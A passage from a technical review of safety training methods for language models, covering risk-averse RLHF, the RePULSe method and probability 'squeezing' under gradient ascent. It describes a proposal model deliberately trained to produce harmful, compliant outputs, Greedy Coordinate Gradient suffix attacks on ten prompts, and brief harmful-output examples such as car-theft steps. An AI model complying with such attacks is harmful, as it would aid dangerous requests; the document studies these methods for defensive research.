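Taken at face value, the results show the adjustable model doing about as well as separate models trained for each level. The average over the worst 80% is the closest of these measures to average reward, and training at a = 0.9 is the closest to ordinary RLHF. By that comparison, training on the worst tenth greatly improved the tail and slightly improved the average. On film reviews, however, Pythia-70M's probability of a positive tone rose from 0.29 to 0.66 over the worst 20% but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 over the worst 80%.

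However, the published scores are hard to rely on. Five fixed RA-RLHF models, tested at four levels on three tasks, give 60 scores for each Pythia size. The larger model always scores exactly 0.05 higher than the smaller one on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 higher on film reviews and 0.005 higher on toxicity. Separate training runs on models that differ 40-fold in size would be unlikely to produce such constant gaps. The Llama scores on Safe-RLHF are likewise always 0.11 or 0.12 above those of Pythia-70M, so the larger models add little independent evidence.

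Some of the scores are also arithmetically impossible as described. For the Pythia-70M model trained at 0.9, the average probability of a positive tone is 0.49 over the worst 40% of outputs and 0.89 over the worst 80%. The outputs in between would have to average 1.29, and a probability can't exceed 1. On Safe-RLHF, the scores of the model trained at 0.7 imply that the third-worst fifth of its outputs averages 12.6 and the next fifth averages 10.3, when it should score at least as high.

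Liu and colleagues also had another language model, Gemma 4, judge the answers for safety, partly to rely less on the model that supplied the reward. On Safe-RLHF, Gemma 4 preferred RA-RLHF models trained at the tested level to the adjustable model 52–56% of the time. In one example of how the setting can change answers, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was asked how to make a poison to kill a boss. At a = 0.2, it refused firmly and advised against it. At 0.8, it also called the idea illegal, but added that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt to make a lethal poison.

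### Choosing the risk level

Liu and colleagues say there is no generally accepted way to choose a, and that people usually pick it for the application and try several values. Studies of energy systems often use values between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.01, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs makes up only 1% of the tail, so CVaR can improve without that failure becoming rarer.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than a single tail average, where a higher cost means a more harmful output. It requires the trained policy to stochastically dominate a reference policy, meaning that the trained policy's outputs exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference policy's do. If training met this condition exactly, it could not make extreme costs more common in exchange for improvements elsewhere.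 Checking the condition at the highest cost levels would still require enough samples to include those rare outputs.

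## RePULSe: training a second model to find the bad outputs

RePULSe ("reducing the probability of undesirable low-reward sequences") addresses the shortage of failures by training a second model to produce them. Zhao and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025. Of the published methods, it comes closest to a direct test of training on filtered bad outputs. The main experiments select outputs with the tilted distribution, but the researchers also tried a hard threshold. One of their baselines takes its bad outputs from the policy itself, as a plain filter does.

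### The training step

RePULSe uses the combined training step introduced earlier:

average over p of (r − b) × ∇ log p − λ × average over σ of ∇ log p

The first part is REINFORCE, with any KL penalty subtracted from the reward r. The second part is gradient ascent on bad samples from σ, which is either the tilted distribution or the threshold distribution. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary RLHF.

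The proposal model, q, supplies the samples for the second part. It is a language model that can start as a copy of the policy, and it trains alongside the policy. One step goes as follows:

1. For each prompt in the batch, draw several outputs from q and score them.
2. Give each output the importance weight p(y | x) × exp(−β r(x, y)) / q(y | x), and divide by the prompt's total so that the weights sum to one.
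3. Use the weighted outputs to update q, so that it follows σ more closely.
4. Use the same outputs and weights to estimate the average over σ.
5. Draw several outputs from the policy to estimate the REINFORCE part.
6. Update the policy with both parts.

On prompt B from the earlier example, the policy fails once in 10,000 times, and ordinary outputs score 1 while failures score −6. Five samples from the policy almost never include a failure, but if q fails half the time, five samples from q include at least one 97% of the time. With β at 2, each failure then has a raw weight of about 33 and each ordinary output about 0.27, so a single failure among the five gets 97% of the penalty.

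Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with β between 5 and 30, and used lower values where the reward model's scores were more spread out. At β = 5, an output that scores one point lower counts about 150 times as much, other things being equal. Most of the penalty for a prompt therefore usually falls on the single worst of the four or five outputs q has just produced.

The factor p in the weight keeps the penalty on failures that the policy might produce. It comes from the current policy, so the target changes during training. In a few tests, basing the target on the original model instead gave worse results.

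### Training the proposal to cover many kinds of failure

A proposal q that finds only one kind of failure is of limited use, because the policy soon learns to avoid that kind. Whether q settles on one kind depends partly on which direction of the KL divergence its training minimises. If 80% of a prompt's failures are insults and 20% are threats, but q produces only insults, then KL(q ‖ σ) is only 0.22, because it averages over q's own outputs. KL(σ ‖ q) is infinite, because it averages over the real failures, including the threats that q never produces. Zhao and colleagues train q to minimise KL(σ ‖ q), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have minimised KL(q ‖ σ).

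This choice also suits small samples. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, an accurate estimate needs roughly exp(KL(σ ‖ q)) samples, so training q to lower this divergence also lowers the number of samples needed. When the divergence is 1.6, about five samples are enough.

The simplest way to reduce KL(σ ‖ q) is to raise the log-probability under q of each sampled output in proportion to its importance weight. The researchers found that this can fail when all of q's samples for a prompt happen to be the same text. The samples then share the weight equally, and the update makes that text more likely, so the next batch is even more likely to contain only that text.

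They avoided this with a version of contrastive twist learning, a technique from their earlier paper *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, which sampled undesirable outputs from a fixed model. The update subtracts a second set of weights from the first. For the first output token, the second weights are all equal, so five samples weighted 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 get multipliers of 0.7, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. For later tokens, the second weights depend on how likely the text so far is under the policy compared with q. If the five samples are identical, the two sets of weights cancel and q doesn't change.

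On average over many batches, the subtraction makes no difference, just as the baseline b makes none in REINFORCE. The two versions did about equally well on a toy problem, but the simpler one gave a worse trade-off between reward and failures in the larger experiments.

The earlier technique steered the policy's word choice with a separate scoring function, called a twist. The twist was either a small addition to the policy's network, which limited what it could learn, or a second language model, which required running two models for every token. In RePULSe, q is a complete language model, and the twist is the ratio of q's probability for a token to the policy's. Sampling therefore uses only q, and the policy then makes one pass over the finished text to calculate the weights.

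Even so, q can miss some kinds of failure, because its updates use only its own samples. If q never produces a threat, it is never trained on one, however large KL(σ ‖ q) is. The objective mainly keeps q from abandoning failures it still occasionally produces. Zhao and colleagues list exploration as an open problem. They expect it to be worse at larger scale and for policies that rarely fail to begin with, since these give q little to learn from.

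### Why REINFORCE on the bad samples failed

The researchers had first planned to use REINFORCE on the bad samples too, with the samples' own average reward as the baseline:

average over σ of (r − average reward over σ) × ∇ log p

This did badly. Nearly all the samples are bad, so the baseline is low, and training raises the probability of any output that is better than the other bad ones. For four bad samples, the multipliers would be:

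| Reward | Baseline −7 (the samples' average) | Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +2 | −6 |
| −6 | +1 | −7 |
| −7 | 0 | −8 |
| −10 | −3 | −11 |

With the low baseline, training makes the first two outputs more common, although both are failures. Zhao and colleagues found that the policy quickly learned to write text that was bad but not the worst.

A higher baseline fixes this. Raising it from −7 to 1 subtracts 8 from every multiplier, which pushes every bad sample down equally and is the same as gradient ascent with a weight of 8. In preliminary tests, setting the baseline to the policy's ordinary average reward did about as well as gradient ascent alone, so the researchers kept gradient ascent, which is simpler.

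CVaR training avoids the problem because its baseline is the reward at the top of the tail. RA-RLHF is more exposed to it because it centres its multipliers on the outputs it keeps.

Zhao's team also considered unlikelihood training, which Lu and colleagues compared with Quark. Unlikelihood training multiplies the gradient ascent update for each token by p/(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. The factor is 1 for a token with a probability of 50% and about 0.01 for one at 1%. This may help early in training, when bad tokens are still common. Zhao's team chose gradient ascent because they expected unlikelihood training to do worse on rare bad tokens, but they did not compare the two.

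### Two tokens and an exact failure probability

In most experiments on rare failures, researchers have to estimate Z from samples. Zhao and colleagues first used a problem small enough to calculate it. They trained DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, on the single prompt "This man is a", and let it write at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. A failure was any output containing one of 19 listed tokens, nearly all of them swear words. The failure probability is then

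Z = chance that the first token is listed + sum, over every other first token, of its probability × the chance that a listed token follows

The model has about 50,000 possible first tokens, so this takes about 50,000 short calculations.

REINFORCE and PPO lowered Z quickly at first, then made little progress. With RePULSe, Z kept falling throughout training and ended much lower. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward. The word list is separate from the reward model, so the policy could not have done well merely by exploiting errors in the scores. None of the later experiments has such an independent measure.

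However, average reward is a poor guide to usefulness. By the end of training, typical outputs from the policy were "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the classifier scored highly but which are useless. The proposal was producing "member ass" and "contributor ass". It combined the policy's usual first word with an offensive second word, as expected from the factor p in its target. "Ass" isn't among the listed tokens, so these outputs don't count as failures, but they show that the proposal was still finding text with low classifier scores after training had made the listed words rare.

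A second version added a KL penalty. With c at 0.1 or 1, the results were essentially the same as with no penalty. With a strong penalty, c at 10, the policy's outputs became varied and sensible again, such as "college professor" and "world leader". Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with REINFORCE on a transformed reward, which subtracts λ × exp(−βr) from each output's reward to punish low scores more heavily. For a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty), RePULSe had the lower failure probability.

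Under a KL penalty, the policy with the highest possible return still fails occasionally, so any policy that fails less often must score lower. But the necessary loss is very small. Removing every failure from a policy that fails with probability Z lowers its return by about c × Z, if the other outputs keep their relative probabilities. If c is 2 and Z is 0.3%, the loss is 0.006 points. When a method loses much more than this, it is because training also changed the other outputs.

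### Experiments with two small chat models

The larger experiments used real chat models, though small ones with short outputs:

| | SmolLM experiment | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
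| Threshold for a failure, η | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient, c | 0.2 | 2 |
| Prompts per step × outputs per prompt | 50 × 5 | 20 × 4 |
| Held-out test outputs per run | 50,000 (10,000 prompts × 5) | 10,000 (2,500 prompts × 4) |
| Training runs for each choice of settings | 10 | 5 |

Both used 20,000 training prompts, some hostile and some ordinary. The hostile ones came from ALERT, a collection of prompts for safety testing.

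RePULSe draws two sets of outputs at each step, one from the policy and one from the proposal, and takes about twice as long as ordinary RLHF. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of outputs, so the baselines went through the prompts four times and RePULSe twice. For SmolLM, that is about 1,600 policy updates for the baselines and 800 for RePULSe.

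Over a whole run, the proposal drew only ten outputs for each SmolLM prompt and eight for each Llama prompt. That is far too few to search each prompt separately for its rare failures, so it has to learn general ways of answering badly and apply them to prompts it has hardly seen.

The four baselines were PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with the transformed reward, and a version of RePULSe that used the policy as its own proposal. The transformed reward worked best with β between about 0.3 and 1, much lower than in RePULSe, probably because the transformed reward's deductions have no upper limit. For an output scoring −5, exp(−βr) is about 150 at β = 1 and about 70 billion at β = 5. RePULSe can use a large β because its weights always sum to one for each prompt.

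The researchers measured average return and the share of held-out outputs with r below η. They chose return because it tracks the distance from the best possible policy, p*:

average return = constant − c × KL(p ‖ p*)

They ran each method with several settings of λ, β and the learning rates. They then compared the methods on their best trade-offs, meaning the settings that no other setting of the same method beat on both measures.

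### Fewer failures for the same return

RePULSe offered better trade-offs than the baselines in both experiments. For SmolLM, the gain appeared at the lower failure probabilities, so a developer who could accept a higher failure rate would have less reason to use it. The best values of λ were usually between 0.1 and 0.2, since higher values reduced return too much and lower values didn't reduce failures enough. RePULSe's lead was larger when every method went through the prompts only twice and so made the same number of policy updates.

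The results appear as graphs, with no table of failure rates, but a second set of graphs showing CVaR gives a rough idea of the scale. Zhao and colleagues chose the tail fraction for CVaR so that outputs in the tail scored about as low as those below η. The fraction was 0.01% for SmolLM and 0.3% for Llama, which suggests failure rates of around one in 10,000 and three in 1,000. For SmolLM, that would mean about five failures in each run's 50,000 test outputs, or fifty over ten runs, which is enough to detect a halving of the rate but not a 10% change. The CVaR results led to the same conclusion as the failure rates, except that for SmolLM the improvement came at the higher values of β.

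These rates are much lower than those MART or Quark measured, and RePULSe made the failures rarer than ordinary RLHF did with the same amount of compute. The evidence has some weaknesses, though.

RePULSe uses the same reward model to train and evaluate the policy, as MART does, so the true improvement may be smaller than the measured one.

The 20-token limit also makes the SmolLM outputs hard to judge. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained policy called this a fascinating question, said that as an AI it had no personal experiences or emotions, and reached the limit at the word "but". It could have gone on to refuse or to list methods. Llama's answers were long enough to show a clear refusal. Both policies still gave sensible answers to questions about drinking water and unblocking a drain.

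The published rates also combine hostile and ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether rare failures on ordinary prompts became rarer. The proposal's outputs give some reason to doubt that they did. On hostile prompts, it learned to comply, and Llama's proposal offered steps for stealing the car. On ordinary prompts, it mostly learned to write nonsense. For example, its answer about the health benefits of water turned into a list of metals in urine. Penalising such answers may improve the policy's ordinary writing. But the researchers had set η low partly to exclude nonsense from their count of failures, so much of the penalty on ordinary prompts went to text that the test would not have counted.

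Finally, RePULSe has more settings to tune than the baselines because the proposal has its own learning rate, and this gives it more chances to produce a good trade-off. Averaging over five or ten runs limits the effect of luck, but the researchers chose the settings with a coarse search, and it is unknown how the baselines would have done with an equally wide search.

### Ten prompts under attack

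Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the trained policies could resist deliberate attacks. They picked ten held-out prompts by hand, including requests for insults for a vegetarian, help with tax fraud in Portugal and a list of vaccines that permanently change DNA. For each prompt, they ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient for 250 steps to find a ten-token suffix that would make the model begin a compliant answer. They then sampled 1,000 outputs to the prompt with its suffix and counted the attack as a success if at least one scored below η.

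RePULSe lowered the attack success rate for a given return in the SmolLM experiment. With Llama, it helped at the higher values of λ. The researchers describe this as "some benefit to adversarial robustness", and their caution seems right because all the attacks used the same ten prompts. Each SmolLM result summarises 100 attacks over ten runs, and each Llama result summarises 50 attacks over five runs.

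An attack can also succeed on this test even if it rarely produces a failure. If a prompt with its suffix fails 0.07% of the time, 1,000 samples have an even chance of including a failure, but an attacker who can try only a few times would usually get nothing from it. So the test mostly shows whether an attack pushed the failure rate above about one in 1,500. This strict criterion is useful for studying rare failures, because a suffix that raises the rate from one in a million to one in a thousand would usually count as a success.

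Some outputs counted as successes because the reward model scored them below η, even though they were absurd. For example, SmolLM's list of vaccines that change DNA began with tetracycline, an antibiotic, and Llama explained how shepherds can administer heroin.

### What the comparisons say about plain filtering

Plain filtering samples from the policy, selects with a hard threshold and lowers the probability of what it selects. The experiments varied these parts separately:

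| Source of bad outputs | Selection | Use in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Tilt | Gradient ascent | Best trade-off at low failure rates |
| Policy | Tilt | Gradient ascent | Less good at low failure rates |
| Proposal | Threshold | Gradient ascent | Worse than the tilt, in limited tests |
| Policy | Threshold | Fixed deduction from the reward | About the same as a tilted deduction, in preliminary tests |
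| Policy | Threshold | Gradient ascent | No separate result |

The second row is the most informative because Zhao and colleagues ran its method in full. That method gets its bad outputs from a different source than RePULSe does, and it had twice as many policy updates. It still did worse where failures were rarest, which fits the earlier arithmetic for batches of five.

The threshold's poor result in the third row probably has a different cause, since q supplied the samples. The researchers' explanation is that the tilt always gives q a direction to move in. q starts as a copy of a policy that fails once in 10,000 times, so its first batches will almost never contain a failure. The threshold then gives every sample zero weight, and q learns nothing. With the tilt, q learns to prefer the worse of its ordinary outputs, which makes still worse ones more likely in the next batch, and it can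 eventually reach real failures. The threshold also treats all failures alike, so it doesn't train q to favour the very worst.

The third row therefore provides little evidence about using a hard threshold with a proposal that has already learned to produce bad outputs. A developer could train q with the tilt and then select its outputs with the threshold. The researchers don't mention trying this.

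The fourth row is the fixed penalty described earlier. In the SmolLM experiment, it did about as well as deducting λ × exp(−βr), so a smooth penalty had no clear advantage when the samples came from the policy. In these tests, training with a threshold of −3 led to fewer outputs below −5 than training with a threshold of −5. (The appendix prints the numbers as 3 and 5, apparently without their minus signs.) Zhao and colleagues suspect that what the policy learns from moderately bad outputs generalises to worse ones.

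Sample counts also support the looser threshold. Suppose one output in 10,000 scores below −5 and one in 500 scores below −3. With batches of 250, an output below −5 would appear about once every 40 steps, and one below −3 about once every two steps. The looser threshold is somewhat less precise but yields twenty times as many examples. It is unknown how loose the threshold can be before the examples stop resembling the failures, and this was a preliminary test of two values on one small model.

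The last row is plain filtering. Neither the second row nor the fourth is a substitute for it, because the second uses the tilt and the fourth lacks the extra weight on prompts where failures are rare. But with four or five samples per prompt, most of that extra weight disappears, so plain filtering would probably have done about as well as the fourth row.

Several refinements to RePULSe also failed to help. The researchers tried raising and lowering β during training, combining RePULSe with the transformed reward, and changing λ during training. In the two-token problem, the final behaviour depended almost entirely on the final value of λ. This suggests that a developer could keep the penalty weak until late in training, though the researchers don't report doing this to save computation.

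### When ordinary training would be the better use of computing power

RePULSe gives up half of the policy's updates to train the proposal, which is worthwhile only if those updates would have achieved little. Zhao and colleagues used fairly high KL penalties so that training would nearly level off within their budget, and going from two passes to four improved the baselines only modestly. With a lower penalty, training took longer to level off. RePULSe with two passes could still beat the baselines with the same number, but it fell far short of the baselines with four. They believe RePULSe would eventually outperform the baselines given enough compute, as it did in the two-token problem with no KL penalty.

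Near-convergence here refers to the average return. With c at 0.2, as in the SmolLM experiment, a perfectly trained policy would make an output that scores five points below the alternatives about 70 billion times less likely relative to them. The remaining failures, at roughly one in 10,000, must therefore mostly reflect unfinished training, except on prompts where almost every output scores badly. The average return had levelled off long before the rate of rare failures had. RePULSe is meant for this situation, because longer ordinary training would barely reduce those failures. With c at 2, as in the Llama experiment, the same five-point gap makes an output only about 12 times less likely, and the KL penalty itself preserves many failures. The penalty on bad samples then has to counteract the KL penalty, and λ sets the balance between them.

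A laboratory training a large model can usually still improve it by training for longer, so it would have to weigh RePULSe against doing that. It would also start from a model that fails less often and work with outputs of thousands of tokens instead of 20 or 100. Zhao and colleagues leave all of this to future work. The results of their two experiments agree across a sevenfold difference in model size, but both models are tiny by current standards.

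### A model trained to be harmful

The proposal is itself a hazard, because its training rewards it for the worst outputs that the policy might produce. If the policy is highly capable, so is the proposal, and anyone who stole it would have a model that complies with dangerous requests. Zhao and colleagues raise this concern but judge the danger small for the models they used. They add that RePULSe gives an attacker no new ability, because reinforcement learning with the sign of the reward reversed would produce a similar model. Theft is still a risk, because a laboratory using the method would have such a model on its servers throughout training.

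The danger lessens somewhat during training. The proposal follows the policy, so as the policy's failures become rarer, the proposal generally produces fewer of them too. This is good for security, but it means the method can still run short of bad outputs to train on.

### Other ways to build a proposal

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of RePULSe or a direct successor. Researchers have further developed proposal distributions for the related purpose of measuring how often a model fails.

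*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generates its proposal samples by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes to push it towards a chosen behaviour. An automatic search looks for an unsafe configuration whose samples, after importance weighting, give estimates with little random error. The researchers applied this method to 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each.

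A steered proposal might help with RePULSe's exploration problem. It often produces bad outputs from the start, so it would not have to find its first failures by chance. RePULSe could still compute the importance weights, because all it needs from the proposal is the probability of each output. Zhao and colleagues stress that their method works with any way of building the proposal. But the steering would need repeated adjustment as the policy changed, and a steered model may write failures that the policy would almost never produce. Those failures would get very small weights.

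*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares weighted ensemble methods, which come from physical simulation, with steered proposals and twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Weighted ensemble methods copy promising partial samples, merge unpromising ones and keep track of the probabilities. In one test, a 33-million-parameter model writes a toxic continuation of a story prompt about once in 80,000 samples. Each method had 14,336 samples, and plain sampling would have about a one-in-six chance of finding at least one toxic story in that many.

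## What lowering bad outputs does to ordinary ones

RePULSe and plain filtering both rely on gradient ascent on bad samples. If the bad text is already rare, most of the change is to ordinary text. Probability moves from other acceptable continuations to the most likely one.

### Where the removed probability goes

At each position, a language model gives every token k a raw score z_k, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

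p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If m is the bad token, the derivative of log p_m with respect to z_k is 1[k = m] − p_k. A step of size s against m therefore makes two changes:

- the bad token's logit falls by s × (1 − p_m)
- every other token's logit rises by s × p_k

The step that lowers z_m also raises the other logits, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the logit of the most likely other token rises most. Ren (2025) calls the result the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Lowering z_m alone would do no harm, because the probability of every other token would grow in the same proportion.

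Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and only the last is bad. Repeated steps of size 1 against it give:

| Steps | Likeliest token | Second | Third | Bad token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 79.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 0.0004% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.00006% |

In the first step, the two acceptable alternatives together lose 9.9 percentage points, about a thousand times the bad token's initial probability. For small steps, a token's probability rises only if it is above the sum of all the squared probabilities, about 0.54 here. The effect doesn't fade as the bad token disappears, because the change in each of the other logits depends on that token's own probability.

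*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple softmax model without language. In a real language model, tokens share parameters, and a bad text contains many tokens. Most are ordinary words that are likely in context, and their logits hardly move. The push is strongest at the few improbable tokens where the text turns bad. In the RePULSe experiment with SmolLM, for example, the proposal's answer about stealing a friend's car began "What a great question!" and then offered methods. The trained policy's answer about stealing cryptocurrency began with the same four words but continued with a disclaimer.

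### Why common mistakes behave differently

If the most likely token is the mistake, the same step spreads probability more evenly. In the example, one step against the 70% token lowers it to 59% and raises the other two ordinary tokens to 28% and 13%.

This may explain why Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, saw no loss of variety when they trained a model only on its own wrong answers. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. One version of the training lowered the probability of wrong answers and ignored correct ones, and another did the reverse. They then measured how often at least one of k sampled answers to a test problem was correct:

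| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

A model that has settled on one way of solving each problem gains little from 256 attempts. Training on correct answers narrowed the model in this way. Training on wrong answers did not, and the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, stayed close to its original level.

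Zhu and colleagues explain this with nearly the same formula as above. The other logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues see this as a benefit because it shifts the model towards options that were already plausible. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same rule as "rich-get-richer" and attributes a collapse in variety to it. The probability of the penalised token largely determines which description fits. Mistakes were common in this experiment, since the original model got more than a third of the MATH problems wrong on a single attempt.

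Their version of the formula also multiplies every change by the probability of the penalised token, so penalising a rare token has little effect. Training on the policy's own samples includes this factor automatically, because rare tokens are seldom sampled. Exact filtering removes the factor by dividing by Z, and a proposal model that keeps finding failures does much the same, so both methods also remove a natural limit on squeezing.

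### Evidence from preference training

Ren looked for the squeezing effect in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The answers usually come from a stored dataset, so the model being trained may already assign the rejected ones very low probability. DPO is then similar to training against rare failures, which also lowers the probability of outputs that are already unlikely.

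The experiments used six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the probabilities of many kinds of text during training, including rephrased answers and random strings of words. During DPO, nearly all of them became less likely, eventually including the preferred answers that the training was meant to make more likely.

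The probability went to whatever was already most likely under the model. Ren built a text from the model's top prediction at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred answer. The text's log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, though such a text need not be a good answer, or even grammatical. Ren suggests that this concentration of probability helps explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases endlessly.

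Ren tested a remedy in which the model was fine-tuned on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, to make the rejected ones less unlikely. The tracked texts then lost probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary DPO model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This remedy suits stored preferences, where the rejected answer is often just the weaker of two decent ones, but a developer working on rare dangerous outputs would first have to train the model to produce them.

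### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing also limits reinforcement learning for mathematics. Their method alternates GRPO with short periods of fine-tuning on the model's own sampled solutions, favouring the less likely ones. They tested it on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and five sets of competition problems, with 128 attempts at each problem. Averaging their results over the five sets gives the share of problems solved at least once:

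| Model size and number of training questions | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 3,000 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| 1.5 billion, 5,000 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| 1.5 billion, 10,000 | 40.0% | 37.3% | 45.3% |
| 7 billion, 3,000 | 34.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion, 5,000 | 34.7% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| 7 billion, 10,000 | 34.7% | 47.3% | 51.3% |

GRPO reduced the number of problems the smaller model could solve, which fits the squeezing account, but greatly increased the number for the larger model. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model started with a more concentrated distribution. SPS did clearly better than GRPO on the smaller model. On the larger one, the gaps were two to four points, or three to six problems out of 150, and one of them favoured GRPO.

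These results are weak evidence about bad samples in particular. GRPO also raises the probability of correct answers, which by itself reduced variety in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The fine-tuning periods probably didn't change the model much, because they lasted only four steps at a time and used a learning rate a thousand times smaller than the reinforcement learning did.

A more direct test measured the log-probability of the text each model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. On the 2024 AIME problems, this was −124.3 before training, −122.4 after GRPO and −124.3 after SPS. The change is in the expected direction but small. On the 2025 problems, the published values for GRPO, SPS and a third method are identical to seven decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

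The paper's proof of the squeezing effect also contains a sign error. The proof lowers one token's logit, holds the others fixed, and concludes that the other tokens become less likely, when they would all become more likely. The effect is real, but it comes from the rise in the other logits, which the proof leaves out.

### Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training, which minimises −log(1 − p) for each bad token, has a brake of its own. The two methods lower the logit of a bad token with probability p by different amounts:

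| Probability of the bad token | Gradient ascent, 1 − p | Unlikelihood training, p |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Unlikelihood training acts most strongly on tokens the model is almost sure to produce. This suits repetition, where the unwanted token is often the most likely, and may be why unlikelihood training did so well in the comparison with Quark. In a long harmful answer, though, it would mostly lower the probability of ordinary words and hardly change the probability of the unlikely token at which the answer turned harmful.

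Unlikelihood training changes ordinary text less than gradient ascent does, mainly because each step changes the model less. In the four-token example, one unlikelihood step lowers the bad token's probability by about 0.015% of its value, compared with 79% for one step of gradient ascent. It would take roughly 24,000 unlikelihood steps to match that single step. By then the ordinary tokens would have shifted about as much as under gradient ascent, because at a single position both methods move the logits in the same direction.

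*Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes a similar limit for preference training, shrinking the updates from rejected answers that are already very unlikely. This makes sense when those answers don't need to become even less likely, but it would weaken the updates a developer wants when training against rare failures.

### What the countermeasures do

The usual protection is to train for reward at the same time. If a good token gets an upward step of the same size as the bad token's downward step, in the same context, the pushes on all the other logits cancel. In the four-token example, raising the second token while lowering the bad one gives probabilities of 52%, 40%, 7% and 0.003%. The most likely token's probability falls, and the bad token still becomes almost four times rarer.

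However, the cancellation needs an identical context, and two answers to the same prompt share a context only until their first different word. Ren tested what happens after that with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training on random sequences as good examples made its predictions more even. Adding an equal number of random sequences as bad examples made the predictions more concentrated, even though the upward and downward steps were the same size.

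Training that raises the probability of good outputs while lowering that of bad ones may need only a small weight on the good ones. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results when correct answers had a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. On MATH, the model then solved 76.6% of problems at the first attempt and 96.7% within 256 attempts.

If two acceptable continuations score equally, average reward is the same whichever one the policy uses, so REINFORCE also has no tendency to restore the one that lost probability. The KL penalty does tend to restore it, because the penalty increases with any departure from the original proportions. But the penalty's gradient on a token's logit is also multiplied by the token's current probability, so it weakens for tokens whose probability is close to zero.

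In the two-token RePULSe experiment, a strong KL penalty stopped repetitive outputs such as "member member". Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier combined with the lack of a penalty for lost fluency, so squeezing may have contributed little to it.

A small penalty weight λ helps only by giving the reward term and the KL penalty time to correct the side effects. With λ at 0.1, one step in the four-token example lowers the bad token's probability by 14% and the second token's from 20% to 19.3%. Ten such steps do roughly what one full step does if the other terms make no corrections. The low values of λ that worked best for RePULSe fit this account, although Zhao and colleagues did not separate squeezing from other causes of lost return.

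### The trade-off that a KL penalty forces

Some loss of return is unavoidable under a KL penalty, even with perfect training. The return of a policy p is the average of r − c × log(p/p₀). Define

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/c) / N

where N makes the probabilities sum to one. Since r = c × log(exp(r/c)), the return can also take this form:

return = c × log N − c × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the single best policy, and any policy with fewer failures must have a lower return.

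In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand failure, with c = 2 and a gap of ten points, the best policy still fails about once in 150,000 outputs. If Z* is this rate, the cheapest way down to a lower rate z leaves the other outputs in their existing proportions, and it costs

c × (z × log(z/Z*) + (1 − z) × log((1 − z)/(1 − Z*)))

Removing every failure would cost about 0.000013 points, and halving the rate about 0.000002.

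Squeezing lowers the return far more than reducing the failure rate requires. Suppose the original probabilities in the four-token example are the best possible for c = 2. The first full step then lowers the return by about 0.05 points, whereas the smallest possible loss for the same failure rate is about 0.00009 points. More than 99% of the loss is therefore a side effect of the method, and a method that disturbed ordinary outputs less could avoid it.

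The second token lost 31% of its probability and the third lost 37%. A comparison based on average return could easily miss these losses, because even a 0.05-point change is hard to see on a reward scale from −10 to 10.

### Over-refusal

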